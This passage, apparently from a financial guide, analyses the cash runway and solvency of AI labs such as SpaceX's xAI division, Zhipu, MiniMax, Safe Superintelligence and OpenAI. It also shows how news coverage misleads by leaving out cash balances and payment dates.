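Bankruptcy law would influence those talks even if nobody went to court. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while it reorganises its debts, and section 365 lets it reject contracts with the judge's approval. The supplier then has a claim for damages, which usually ranks alongside other unsecured debts. The Code also limits a landlord's claim for future rent on land and buildings to at most three years' worth. That could greatly reduce what a lab owes on a 20-year data centre lease,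 though the limit doesn't apply to contracts for power or cloud computing.

Using this power would do a frontier lab serious harm. Its researchers could leave within days, and companies that had built products on its models would have good reason to move to a rival. A lab therefore gains more from threatening Chapter 11 than from filing, and its suppliers know this.

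## Assessing labs inside larger groups, newly listed labs and labs with little revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and many filings and leaks describe their finances. Some of their competitors have a parent company that funds them, some went public only this year, and some have almost no revenue. An analyst still has to compare these labs' cash with their bills, but the figures come from different sources.

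### Labs inside a larger group

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit can't run out of money separately from their parents, which pay for their staff and computing. An analyst therefore has to calculate runway for the whole group and also judge how much its managers are prepared to spend on the lab.

Google's parent, Alphabet, had free cash flow of about $73 billion in 2025, and Meta had about $44 billion, after paying for their data centres. Both planned to spend far more on data centres in 2026, so the 2025 figures are only a starting point. Neither company publishes separate accounts for its lab.

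A parent's willingness to pay is harder to measure than its ability to pay. Meta's virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost about $19 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the division's staff, though it could easily have afforded to keep them. A lab inside a rich group is more likely to face cuts like these than to miss a payment. The lab is safer if the parent's main products depend on its models, as Google's search engine depends on Gemini.

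### SpaceX's AI division

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is harder to assess because its AI division is large compared with the rest of the group. The division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the division's 2025 free cash flow at about −$14 billion. That is much worse than the loss because of spending on chips and buildings.

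In October, SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the growth in AI revenue partly to computing leases, the Grok chatbot and the purchase of the coding company Cursor. The AI division's capital spending also grew.

| SpaceX in 2026 | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $0.8bn | $7.6bn |
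| AI capital spending | $7.7bn | $16.4bn |
| AI capital spending minus AI revenue | $6.9bn | $8.9bn |
| Revenue of the whole group | $4.7bn | $14.6bn |

Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives the first-quarter AI revenue, EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the third-quarter AI figures, and Boucher's *SpaceX Q3 2026* (2026) gives the group's third-quarter revenue. In the third quarter, AI capital spending alone exceeded SpaceX's total revenue from rockets, satellites and AI. If SpaceX paid for that equipment in cash, it must have burned money in the same quarter in which it announced a profit.

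SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March, and its cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months. At that pace the cash would have lasted just over five more months. SpaceX has since sold shares to the public, so an analyst should start from the balance sheet in the latest quarterly filing instead of the March figures.

#### Rent from rivals

Much of the division's revenue comes from competitors. Anthropic's contract, at its full rate of $1.25 billion a month, accounts for half of the division's third-quarter revenue. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Together the contracts would bring in $6.5 billion a quarter, about 40% of what the division spent on equipment and buildings in the third quarter.

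The income from Anthropic helps SpaceX pay its bills, but Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX would then lose $15 billion a year in income unless it found another tenant, and it would still owe its lenders.

The rent also makes it hard to see how the lab is doing. Subtracting Anthropic's payments leaves at most $3.8 billion of third-quarter revenue for Grok, Cursor, advertising on X and all other leases. *SpaceX's IPO*, by The Innovation Attorney, points out that the prospectus had no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or for sales of xAI's models to developers. The article also argues that much of the capacity was underused before Anthropic rented it, in which case Grok lost little. But a parent that can earn $15 billion a year by renting capacity to a rival has less reason to keep its best chips for its own models, so SpaceX could become financially safer while its lab falls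 behind.

### Hong Kong's rules for loss-making technology companies

Two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu uses the brand name Z.ai and trades as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Both listed under Chapter 18C, which the exchange added to its listing rules in 2023 for technology companies that can't pass its ordinary financial tests.

Chapter 18C separates "commercial" companies, which had at least HK$250 million of revenue in their last audited year, from "pre-commercial" ones. A commercial company needs enough working capital to cover all its costs for at least 12 months from the date of its prospectus, according to JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C*. A pre-commercial company needs 125% of those costs. HKEX's 2023 conclusions on the new rules include this "Enhanced Working Capital Requirement"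 among the extra conditions for pre-commercial companies. In July 2026 the exchange opened Chapter 18C to technology companies that could also pass the ordinary tests, but the summary of changes in HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026) lists no change to the working capital requirements.

The rule is stricter than a runway calculation in one way. It compares cash with costs rather than burn, so customers' payments don't reduce the cash a company needs. MiniMax, a pre-commercial company, had cash operating costs of $274 million in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace it needed about $456 million to pass, and it had about $1 billion before the listing. But a company has to pass only when it lists, and it can double its spending the following year.

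Both prospectuses also give a monthly burn rate and use it to estimate how long the company's money will last, with and without the proceeds of the listing. American prospectuses rarely include these figures. The estimates depend on the companies' assumptions, and the two companies define burn differently.

### Zhipu: 27 months, if nothing grows

Zhipu's prospectus reports 8.94 billion yuan of available money at the end of October 2025 and an average burn of 327 million yuan a month in the first half of that year.

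| Money counted | Months |
|---|---|
| Cash, short-term investments and committed bank credit | 27.3 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the listing proceeds | 28.5 |
| The same, plus all the listing proceeds | 38.9 |

Zhipu set aside a tenth of the proceeds for working capital and most of the rest for research. The better estimate is 28.5 months if the research money pays for new projects, and 38.9 months if it pays for work the company was already doing.

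Zhipu's runway calculation includes undrawn bank credit, which makes the runway look longer. It also counts money moved into wealth-management products as burn, although Zhipu still owns those products, and this makes the runway look shorter. Zhipu's operations alone used about 221 million yuan a month.

The estimate also assumes no significant hiring or large equipment purchases, which is hard to believe of a company that was raising money to expand. Zhipu's burn in early 2025 was already 68% above its 2024 average. If it rose 68% a year from there, the money, including all the listing proceeds, would last about 26 months instead of 39.

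In January 2026, Zhipu sold 8.5% of the company for $552 million, by Stockopedia's figure. In June it planned to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) by listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). In July it sought about $4 billion more in Hong Kong, as The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reported from a term sheet. The July offering sought seven times as much money as the January sale for about 4.5% of the company, at around 14 times the January share price.

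At the burn rate in the prospectus, $4 billion would last Zhipu nearly seven years. Its spending has almost certainly risen since then, but no plausible cost saving could have extended its runway as much. This is good evidence that investors' enthusiasm matters more than the cash balance, at least while the enthusiasm lasts.

### MiniMax: about three years before its listing

MiniMax had $1,046 million available at the end of September 2025, including $39 million of undrawn bank credit. It assumed a future burn of $27.9 million a month, about 1.3 times its 2024 average. At that rate, the money would last 37 months. This is more cautious than Zhipu's assumption, since MiniMax had actually burned $23.5 million a month so far in 2025.

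Part of that low burn came from paying suppliers more slowly. MiniMax took an average of 92 days to pay for cloud services in the first nine months of 2025, up from 74 days in 2024, although its prospectus describes normal terms of 30 to 90 days. Its unpaid bills grew by $19 million, equal to 9% of its burn for the period, a saving the company can't repeat indefinitely.

MiniMax's burn is easy to overstate by a factor of ten. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* put it at around $280 million a month, which would have left the company with less than four months of cash. But MiniMax's prospectus reports a burn of $261 million for all of 2024.

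In September 2025 the company's liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.3 billion, but $2.3 billion of the liabilities were preferred shares that would turn into ordinary shares when it listed. Most of the $512 million loss it reported for the first nine months of 2025 came from increases in the value of those shares, the same effect that produced Anthropic's $80 billion loss.

MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025 and ended the year with a cash balance of $1,050 million, according to its results release, carried by Kosmo. The online brokerage Longport breaks that balance into $508 million of cash and equivalents, $509 million of financial assets, and restricted cash and deposits, and reports that the January listing brought in about $680 million after costs. Excluding the restricted cash and deposits, MiniMax had about $1.7 billion after listing, which would last five years at a burn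 of $27.9 million a month, or about two and a half years if the burn doubled every year.

In August 2026 MiniMax asked shareholders to renew its general permission to issue new shares, which may mean it is already preparing to raise more money (MiniMax, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, 2026).

Dividing cash by burn works better for MiniMax than for Anthropic, because MiniMax's prospectus reports no significant capital commitments and no guarantees of other companies' debts. But "capital commitments" usually means equipment and buildings, so an analyst should still look for minimum payments to cloud providers.

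### Labs with little or no revenue

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are American start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives. They have little revenue, so their finances depend mainly on their cash, staff costs and computing contracts.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. It sells a service for customising AI models but hasn't disclosed the revenue. Neither company publishes its cash balance, its payroll or the terms of its computing contracts, and either may have raised more since.

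Suppose an imaginary lab, Cedar, has $2 billion in cash and no customers. Each employee costs it $1 million a year in cash. Google's contract with SpaceX works out at about $100,000 per chip per year, so Cedar pays the same. (That price may be high for a small lab, since the contract probably covers more than the chips.)

| Cedar's size | Yearly cost | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 staff and 2,000 chips | $0.3bn | 6 years 8 months |
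| 200 staff and 2,000 chips | $0.4bn | 5 years |
| 100 staff and 10,000 chips | $1.1bn | 1 year 10 months |

Cedar can afford to double its staff, but one large computing contract uses up most of its runway, so the news to watch for is an announcement of such a contract. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia announced plans to deploy at least a gigawatt of computing, and Nvidia invested in the lab. A gigawatt costs tens of billions of dollars, many times what the lab raised in 2025, so either other companies will pay for most of it or the plan depends on future funding.

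Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a small lab's research budget is closer to its larger rivals' than the totals suggest, because the rivals spend so much on serving customers and building products. His point was fair for 2025 but looks weaker now. At the rate Anthropic spent on research in the first half of 2026, all the money Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 would last less than two months. A lab like this can stay solvent for years and still fall too far behind to raise another round. It can also lose staff to richer companies, and both labs have already lost co-founders.

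Outsiders can check some of a lab's funding through Form D, a short notice that an American company usually files with the SEC when it sells shares privately. The notice gives the size of the offering and the amount sold so far. Some companies use an exemption that doesn't require one, so the absence of a notice doesn't mean that no shares were sold.

Mistral, a French lab with revenue but much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, has started to borrow. In March 2026 it raised $830 million of debt from banks to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre near Paris. Free cash flow leaves out loan repayments, so an analyst has to add them to Mistral's burn. A lab that rents its chips can cut back when the contract ends, but Mistral will still owe the banks even if the chips lose their value before it has repaid the debt.

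### Where to look for each type of lab

| Type of lab | Best source | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a larger group | The parent's cash flow statement and its figures for each division | Can the parent afford the lab, and would it keep paying if the lab fell behind? |
| Newly listed | The prospectus, then later reports on the exchange's website | How long does the cash last if the burn keeps rising? |
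| Little or no revenue | Form D notices, and announcements of funding and computing deals | Has the lab signed a computing contract that its cash can't cover? |
| Borrowing to buy chips | Loan announcements and any accounts the company files | Can it make the repayments if revenue stays flat? |

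## Spotting reports that mislead by leaving out the cash position

Most people learn about a lab's finances from the news. A news story can get every figure right and still mislead by leaving one out. Four omissions are common, and each usually misleads in a predictable direction.

| What the story gives | What it leaves out | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A loss | The cash balance | Exaggerates the danger |
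| Revenue | Compute obligations | Hides the danger |
| A cash balance | When the bills fall due | Hides the danger |
| Total obligations | The dates | Exaggerates the danger |

The effect can reverse if the lab has little cash. Stability AI's losses were trivial next to OpenAI's, yet it couldn't pay its suppliers.

### A loss with no cash balance

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), published on Futurism on 12 November 2026, reports that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The article also covers revenue growth and the $50 billion annualized revenue figure, but it leaves out OpenAI's cash balance, cash burn and compute obligations. It ends by warning that labs must learn to make money "instead of burning it", which treats the operating loss as if it were cash burn.

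OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. Without that figure, a reader would probably conclude that OpenAI is losing $3.6 billion a month and could collapse at any time, but the cash would cover losses of that size for over two years. That estimate is too generous, because OpenAI's forecast implies a burn of $14 billion to $19 billion in the fourth quarter. At that rate, $100 billion would last 16 to 21 months, so OpenAI has a serious funding problem but not an immediate one.

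Landymore could not have cited the $100 billion balance, which only came out in December. But OpenAI's March balance of $73 billion was already public, and other writers handled the same Wall Street Journal report more carefully. A day earlier, 金融界 had warned readers not to equate the operating loss with cash going out.

Landymore's 2 December follow-up, "OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble", gives the $13.5 billion loss for the same quarter and describes the stalled funding round, but again omits the cash balance.

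### Revenue with no bills

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, covered the same quarter without mentioning a loss. It reported that revenue had nearly tripled in a year, that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and that the company had "regained momentum" while Anthropic's growth slowed.

A reader would conclude that OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic and in better financial health than before. That was true of revenue growth for the quarter. But OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue, while Anthropic's operations brought in $2.7 billion of cash. OpenAI also has much larger bills coming. The reported Oracle contract alone would cost an average of one and a half times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue each year from 2027.

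Bloomberg relied on one person's account of an investor call and may not have had the loss figure. But a sentence saying that OpenAI still spends far more than it earns would have corrected the impression.

### Cash and obligations with no dates

金融界's *现金储备远超美国几乎所有公司！Anthropic(ANT.US)手握1317亿美元冲刺IPO，募资后现金或超2300亿* (2026) says in its headline that Anthropic has more cash than almost any other American company, and adds in the article that it had more than Nvidia and Apple combined. A reader who saw only the headline would think the company was very unlikely to fail.

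The article does list Anthropic's obligations, which were $587 billion at the end of June, in contracts lasting from one to 20 years, plus about $245 billion signed later. A reader who saw that the $131.7 billion of cash covers less than a sixth of this total might decide that Anthropic was insolvent.

The payment schedule leads to a different conclusion from either. About $71 billion falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, and the September cash balance would cover almost twice that, without counting revenue or the money from the listing. Payments average $117 billion a year from late 2027, so the danger missing from the headline starts then. The writer probably couldn't have included the schedule, since coverage of it dates from Anthropic's November filings.

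Compute commitments tend to look alarming when reported as a total without dates. The headline of Almazora (2026), *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, gives no dates for the $518 billion, which is about 113 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. According to the article, the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run to 2033 or later. If the Broadcom leases last five years, the firm contracts average about $63 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

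The article also says that Anthropic has committed to spending "at least" $518 billion, which its own list contradicts. The total includes up to $84.5 billion for computing from xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion that it expects to spend with AMD. The remaining $414 billion is the 80% of the total that Almazora says Anthropic must pay regardless of use.

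The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* describes OpenAI's spending commitments as roughly 100 times its 2025 revenue, but this compares about eight years of planned spending with one year of sales. Spread evenly, the $1.4 trillion in commitments comes to $175 billion a year, which is still 13 times 2025 revenue.

### What the fuller reports add

Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, mentions "losses of over $80 billion this year" in the headline and calls the company's finances shaky in the summary line. A reader who divided Anthropic's cash by that loss would conclude that the company would run out of cash in nine or ten months.

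The next day Tully reported the same loss in Fortune but explained that most of it was a non-cash charge. The article also gives Anthropic's cash, its positive free cash flow, and the $630 billion total of seven computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. These figures show that Anthropic wasn't using up its cash in the first half of 2026 and that the risk is in future bills.

Tully's figure of $122 billion for Anthropic's June balance is probably wrong. 金融界 reports $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments, which add up to $131.7 billion. If 金融界 is right, the balance barely changed over the summer, since it was $131.9 billion at the end of September. This doesn't affect the estimate of about $250 billion after the listing, which starts from the September balance.

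The table compares what six articles report. A dash means that the article has no figure.

| Article | Loss | Cash | Burn or free cash flow | Compute obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landymore, 12 November | $10.9bn | – | – | – |
| Landymore, 2 December | $13.5bn | – | – | – |
| The Straits Times, 11 November | – | – | – | – |
| 金融界, 28 October | – | $131.7bn | – | $587bn, plus $245bn |
| Tully, 27 October | $80bn | $122bn | +$3.45bn | $630bn |
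| Ehsan, 2 December | $13.5bn | Over $100bn | −$45bn (2026 forecast) | About $750bn |

Anthropic is easier to cover than OpenAI because it has published a prospectus, while even potential investors in OpenAI can struggle to get figures. One investor complained to The Economist that in fundraising talks "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI is burning. Ehsan's article shows that a reporter can still collect the main figures for OpenAI, although it doesn't give the date of the cash balance.

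### Predictions that OpenAI would run out of money

Commentators have predicted OpenAI's bankruptcy since at least 2023. That August, Analytics India Magazine suggested that the company might go bankrupt by the end of 2024, according to Business Standard's *ChatGPT costs $700,000 daily, maker may go bankrupt in 2024*. The magazine estimated that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run and assumed that investors might stop funding the company.

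Running ChatGPT at that price would cost about $255 million a year, and Microsoft had just invested $10 billion. OpenAI had other costs and received Microsoft's money in instalments, but the daily cost alone was far too small to support the prediction. The prediction depended almost entirely on Microsoft and the other investors withdrawing, which they didn't do.

#### The 2024 loss estimate

In July 2024, The Information's *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year* used internal financial data to estimate OpenAI's loss. The estimate was based on costs of about $8.5 billion and revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, according to *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Information concluded that OpenAI "will need to raise more cash in the next 12 months or so".

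Other outlets turned this into a stronger claim. heise's *OpenAI threatened with losses of 5 billion US dollars* said the reporting suggested OpenAI would run out of money within 12 months. Running out of money is a different prediction from needing to raise it, because it also assumes that nobody will invest.

The Information was right on both counts. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reported in September that OpenAI itself expected to lose about $5 billion that year. In October the company raised $6.6 billion, possibly the largest venture capital round in American history, according to Axios' *Why OpenAI burns through billions* (2024), which warned that the money would last only so long.

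The loss was also a poor guide to how urgently OpenAI needed cash. It burned only $340 million in the first half of 2024 and had $1 billion left before the October round, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. That $1 billion would have covered less than two and a half months of a $5 billion annual loss, but about a year and a half of spending at the first-half burn rate. Microsoft appeared to be covering some of OpenAI's cloud costs with credits, which probably explains part of the gap. So even without new investors, OpenAI would probably have lasted into 2025.

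#### Mallaby's bet

The best-known prediction that OpenAI will run out of money is by Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, an essay published in The New York Times on 13 January 2026, he bet that this would happen within 18 months, or by mid-July 2027. Mallaby expects AI itself to succeed, but he argues that independent labs need more money than investors will supply before the profits arrive, and that Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company will probably absorb OpenAI.

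Mallaby used OpenAI's own projections, in which its yearly cash burn grew from over $8 billion in 2025 to over $40 billion in 2028, and a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, but the essay gives no cash balance and no dates for the $1.4 trillion. Later coverage sometimes made the prediction sound more urgent. The headline of Tech Newsday's *OpenAI could run out of money in months, financial expert warns* (2026) shortens 18 months to "months", though the article's opening lines give the full period.

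Six weeks after the essay, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March the round had reached $122 billion. Mallaby had written that the capital markets seemed unlikely to deliver the money OpenAI needed, and so far he has been wrong. However, Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell OpenAI computing or chips, promised almost three-quarters of the $110 billion, and investors with nothing to sell to OpenAI supplied much less.

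The arithmetic behind the bet holds up well. OpenAI had $40 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2025. If it had burned the $25 billion it forecast for 2026 and about $30 billion in 2027, it would have run out around the end of June 2027, almost exactly when Mallaby predicted. At the rate it now expects to burn cash, the $40 billion would have run out before the end of 2026.

Mallaby's deadline of mid-2027, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* also gives, hasn't passed. OpenAI will probably outlast it, because it should have about $43 billion left at the end of June 2027 even if its revenue doesn't grow that year. By July 2026, Mallaby was discussing a "real chance" that OpenAI would run out of money in the next 18 months, according to Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*. That moves the deadline to around the end of 2027, when OpenAI's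 cash would run out if sales stayed flat and it raised no more money. Moving the deadline also makes the forecast harder to score.

| Prediction | Main assumption | Money raised afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt by the end of 2024 (August 2023) | Investors stop paying | $6.6bn in October 2024 | Wrong about access to capital, and the costs cited were too small |
| Must raise money within about 12 months (The Information, July 2024) | Loss of up to $5bn | $6.6bn in October 2024 | Right |
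| Out of money within 12 months (heise) | The same loss, and no new investment | $6.6bn in October 2024 | Wrong about access to capital, and treated a loss as burn |
| Out of money by July 2027 (Mallaby, January 2026) | Investors won't cover the burn | $122bn in March 2026 and $11bn by November | Wrong about access to capital so far |

#### The forecasters' defense

New investors can rescue a company that was about to run out of money, so a rescue doesn't prove that a forecaster miscalculated. OpenAI needed the money it raised in 2024 and 2026. Forecasters might also argue that their warnings help by pushing a company to raise money earlier.

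The pessimists underestimated OpenAI's spending. In October 2024, The Decoder reported on an analysis of OpenAI's documents that put its 2026 loss at $14 billion, excluding stock compensation. On the same basis, OpenAI lost $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. Its 2026 burn will also exceed the $40 billion that Mallaby cited for 2028.

Still, "OpenAI will run out of money" is a prediction about investors as well as spending, and OpenAI's investors have repeatedly put in more money. A forecaster who means only that OpenAI will need new money by a certain date should say so. Readers can then check the forecast against the company's cash and burn, whatever investors decide.

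Past fundraising doesn't prove that investors will always pay. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, $40 billion in 2025 and $122 billion in early 2026, so each round was harder to match than the last. Its autumn round is still short of its target, even though that target was reduced.

### The least a fair report should state

A fair report on a lab's solvency needs four figures, with a source for each.

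- **Cash on hand and its date.** Anthropic's cash rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.7 billion six months later, so a balance without a date could be wrong by more than $100 billion.
- **Cash burn and its definition.** Cyprus Mail (2025) wrote that OpenAI "spent" $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, but research and development alone cost $6.7 billion. The $2.5 billion must be the net cash it used.
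- **Obligations due within 12 months.** If the lab has not published this figure, the report should say so.
- **Funding promised but not received.** OpenAI announced $110 billion of investment in February, but its cash and securities had risen by only $33 billion by the end of March.

Even a short report can include the cash position. The Cyprus Mail story is only a few paragraphs long, but it gives OpenAI's cash and securities ($17.5 billion at mid-2025) as well as its revenue and burn.

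For the two largest labs, the figures in early December 2026 were:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash on hand | More than $100bn on 30 September | $131.9bn on 30 September, plus $117.6bn from the November listing, before fees |
| Cash burn | $45bn forecast for 2026 | None: operations brought in $6.6bn in nine months |
| Obligations due within 12 months | Not published | $70.7bn from October 2026 |
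| Funding promised but not received | Unclear; perhaps $30bn or more from the March round | About $15bn of undrawn credit |
| Source | Unnamed people and leaked documents | Company filings |

Landymore's November article states that OpenAI's "operating losses in the third quarter topped $10.9 billion". With figures that were already public that day, the sentence could have read:

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter, not counting $2.6 billion in stock pay. OpenAI had $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to documents it gave investors, and has since received $11 billion from a new funding round, according to Bloomberg. It is trying to raise up to $9 billion more. In July it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, the Financial Times reported. It has not published what it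 owes for computing over the next 12 months.

Since 1 December, a reporter has been able to replace the March balance with the September balance of more than $100 billion, and the five-year projection with the forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026. The reporter could attribute both newer figures to unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances.
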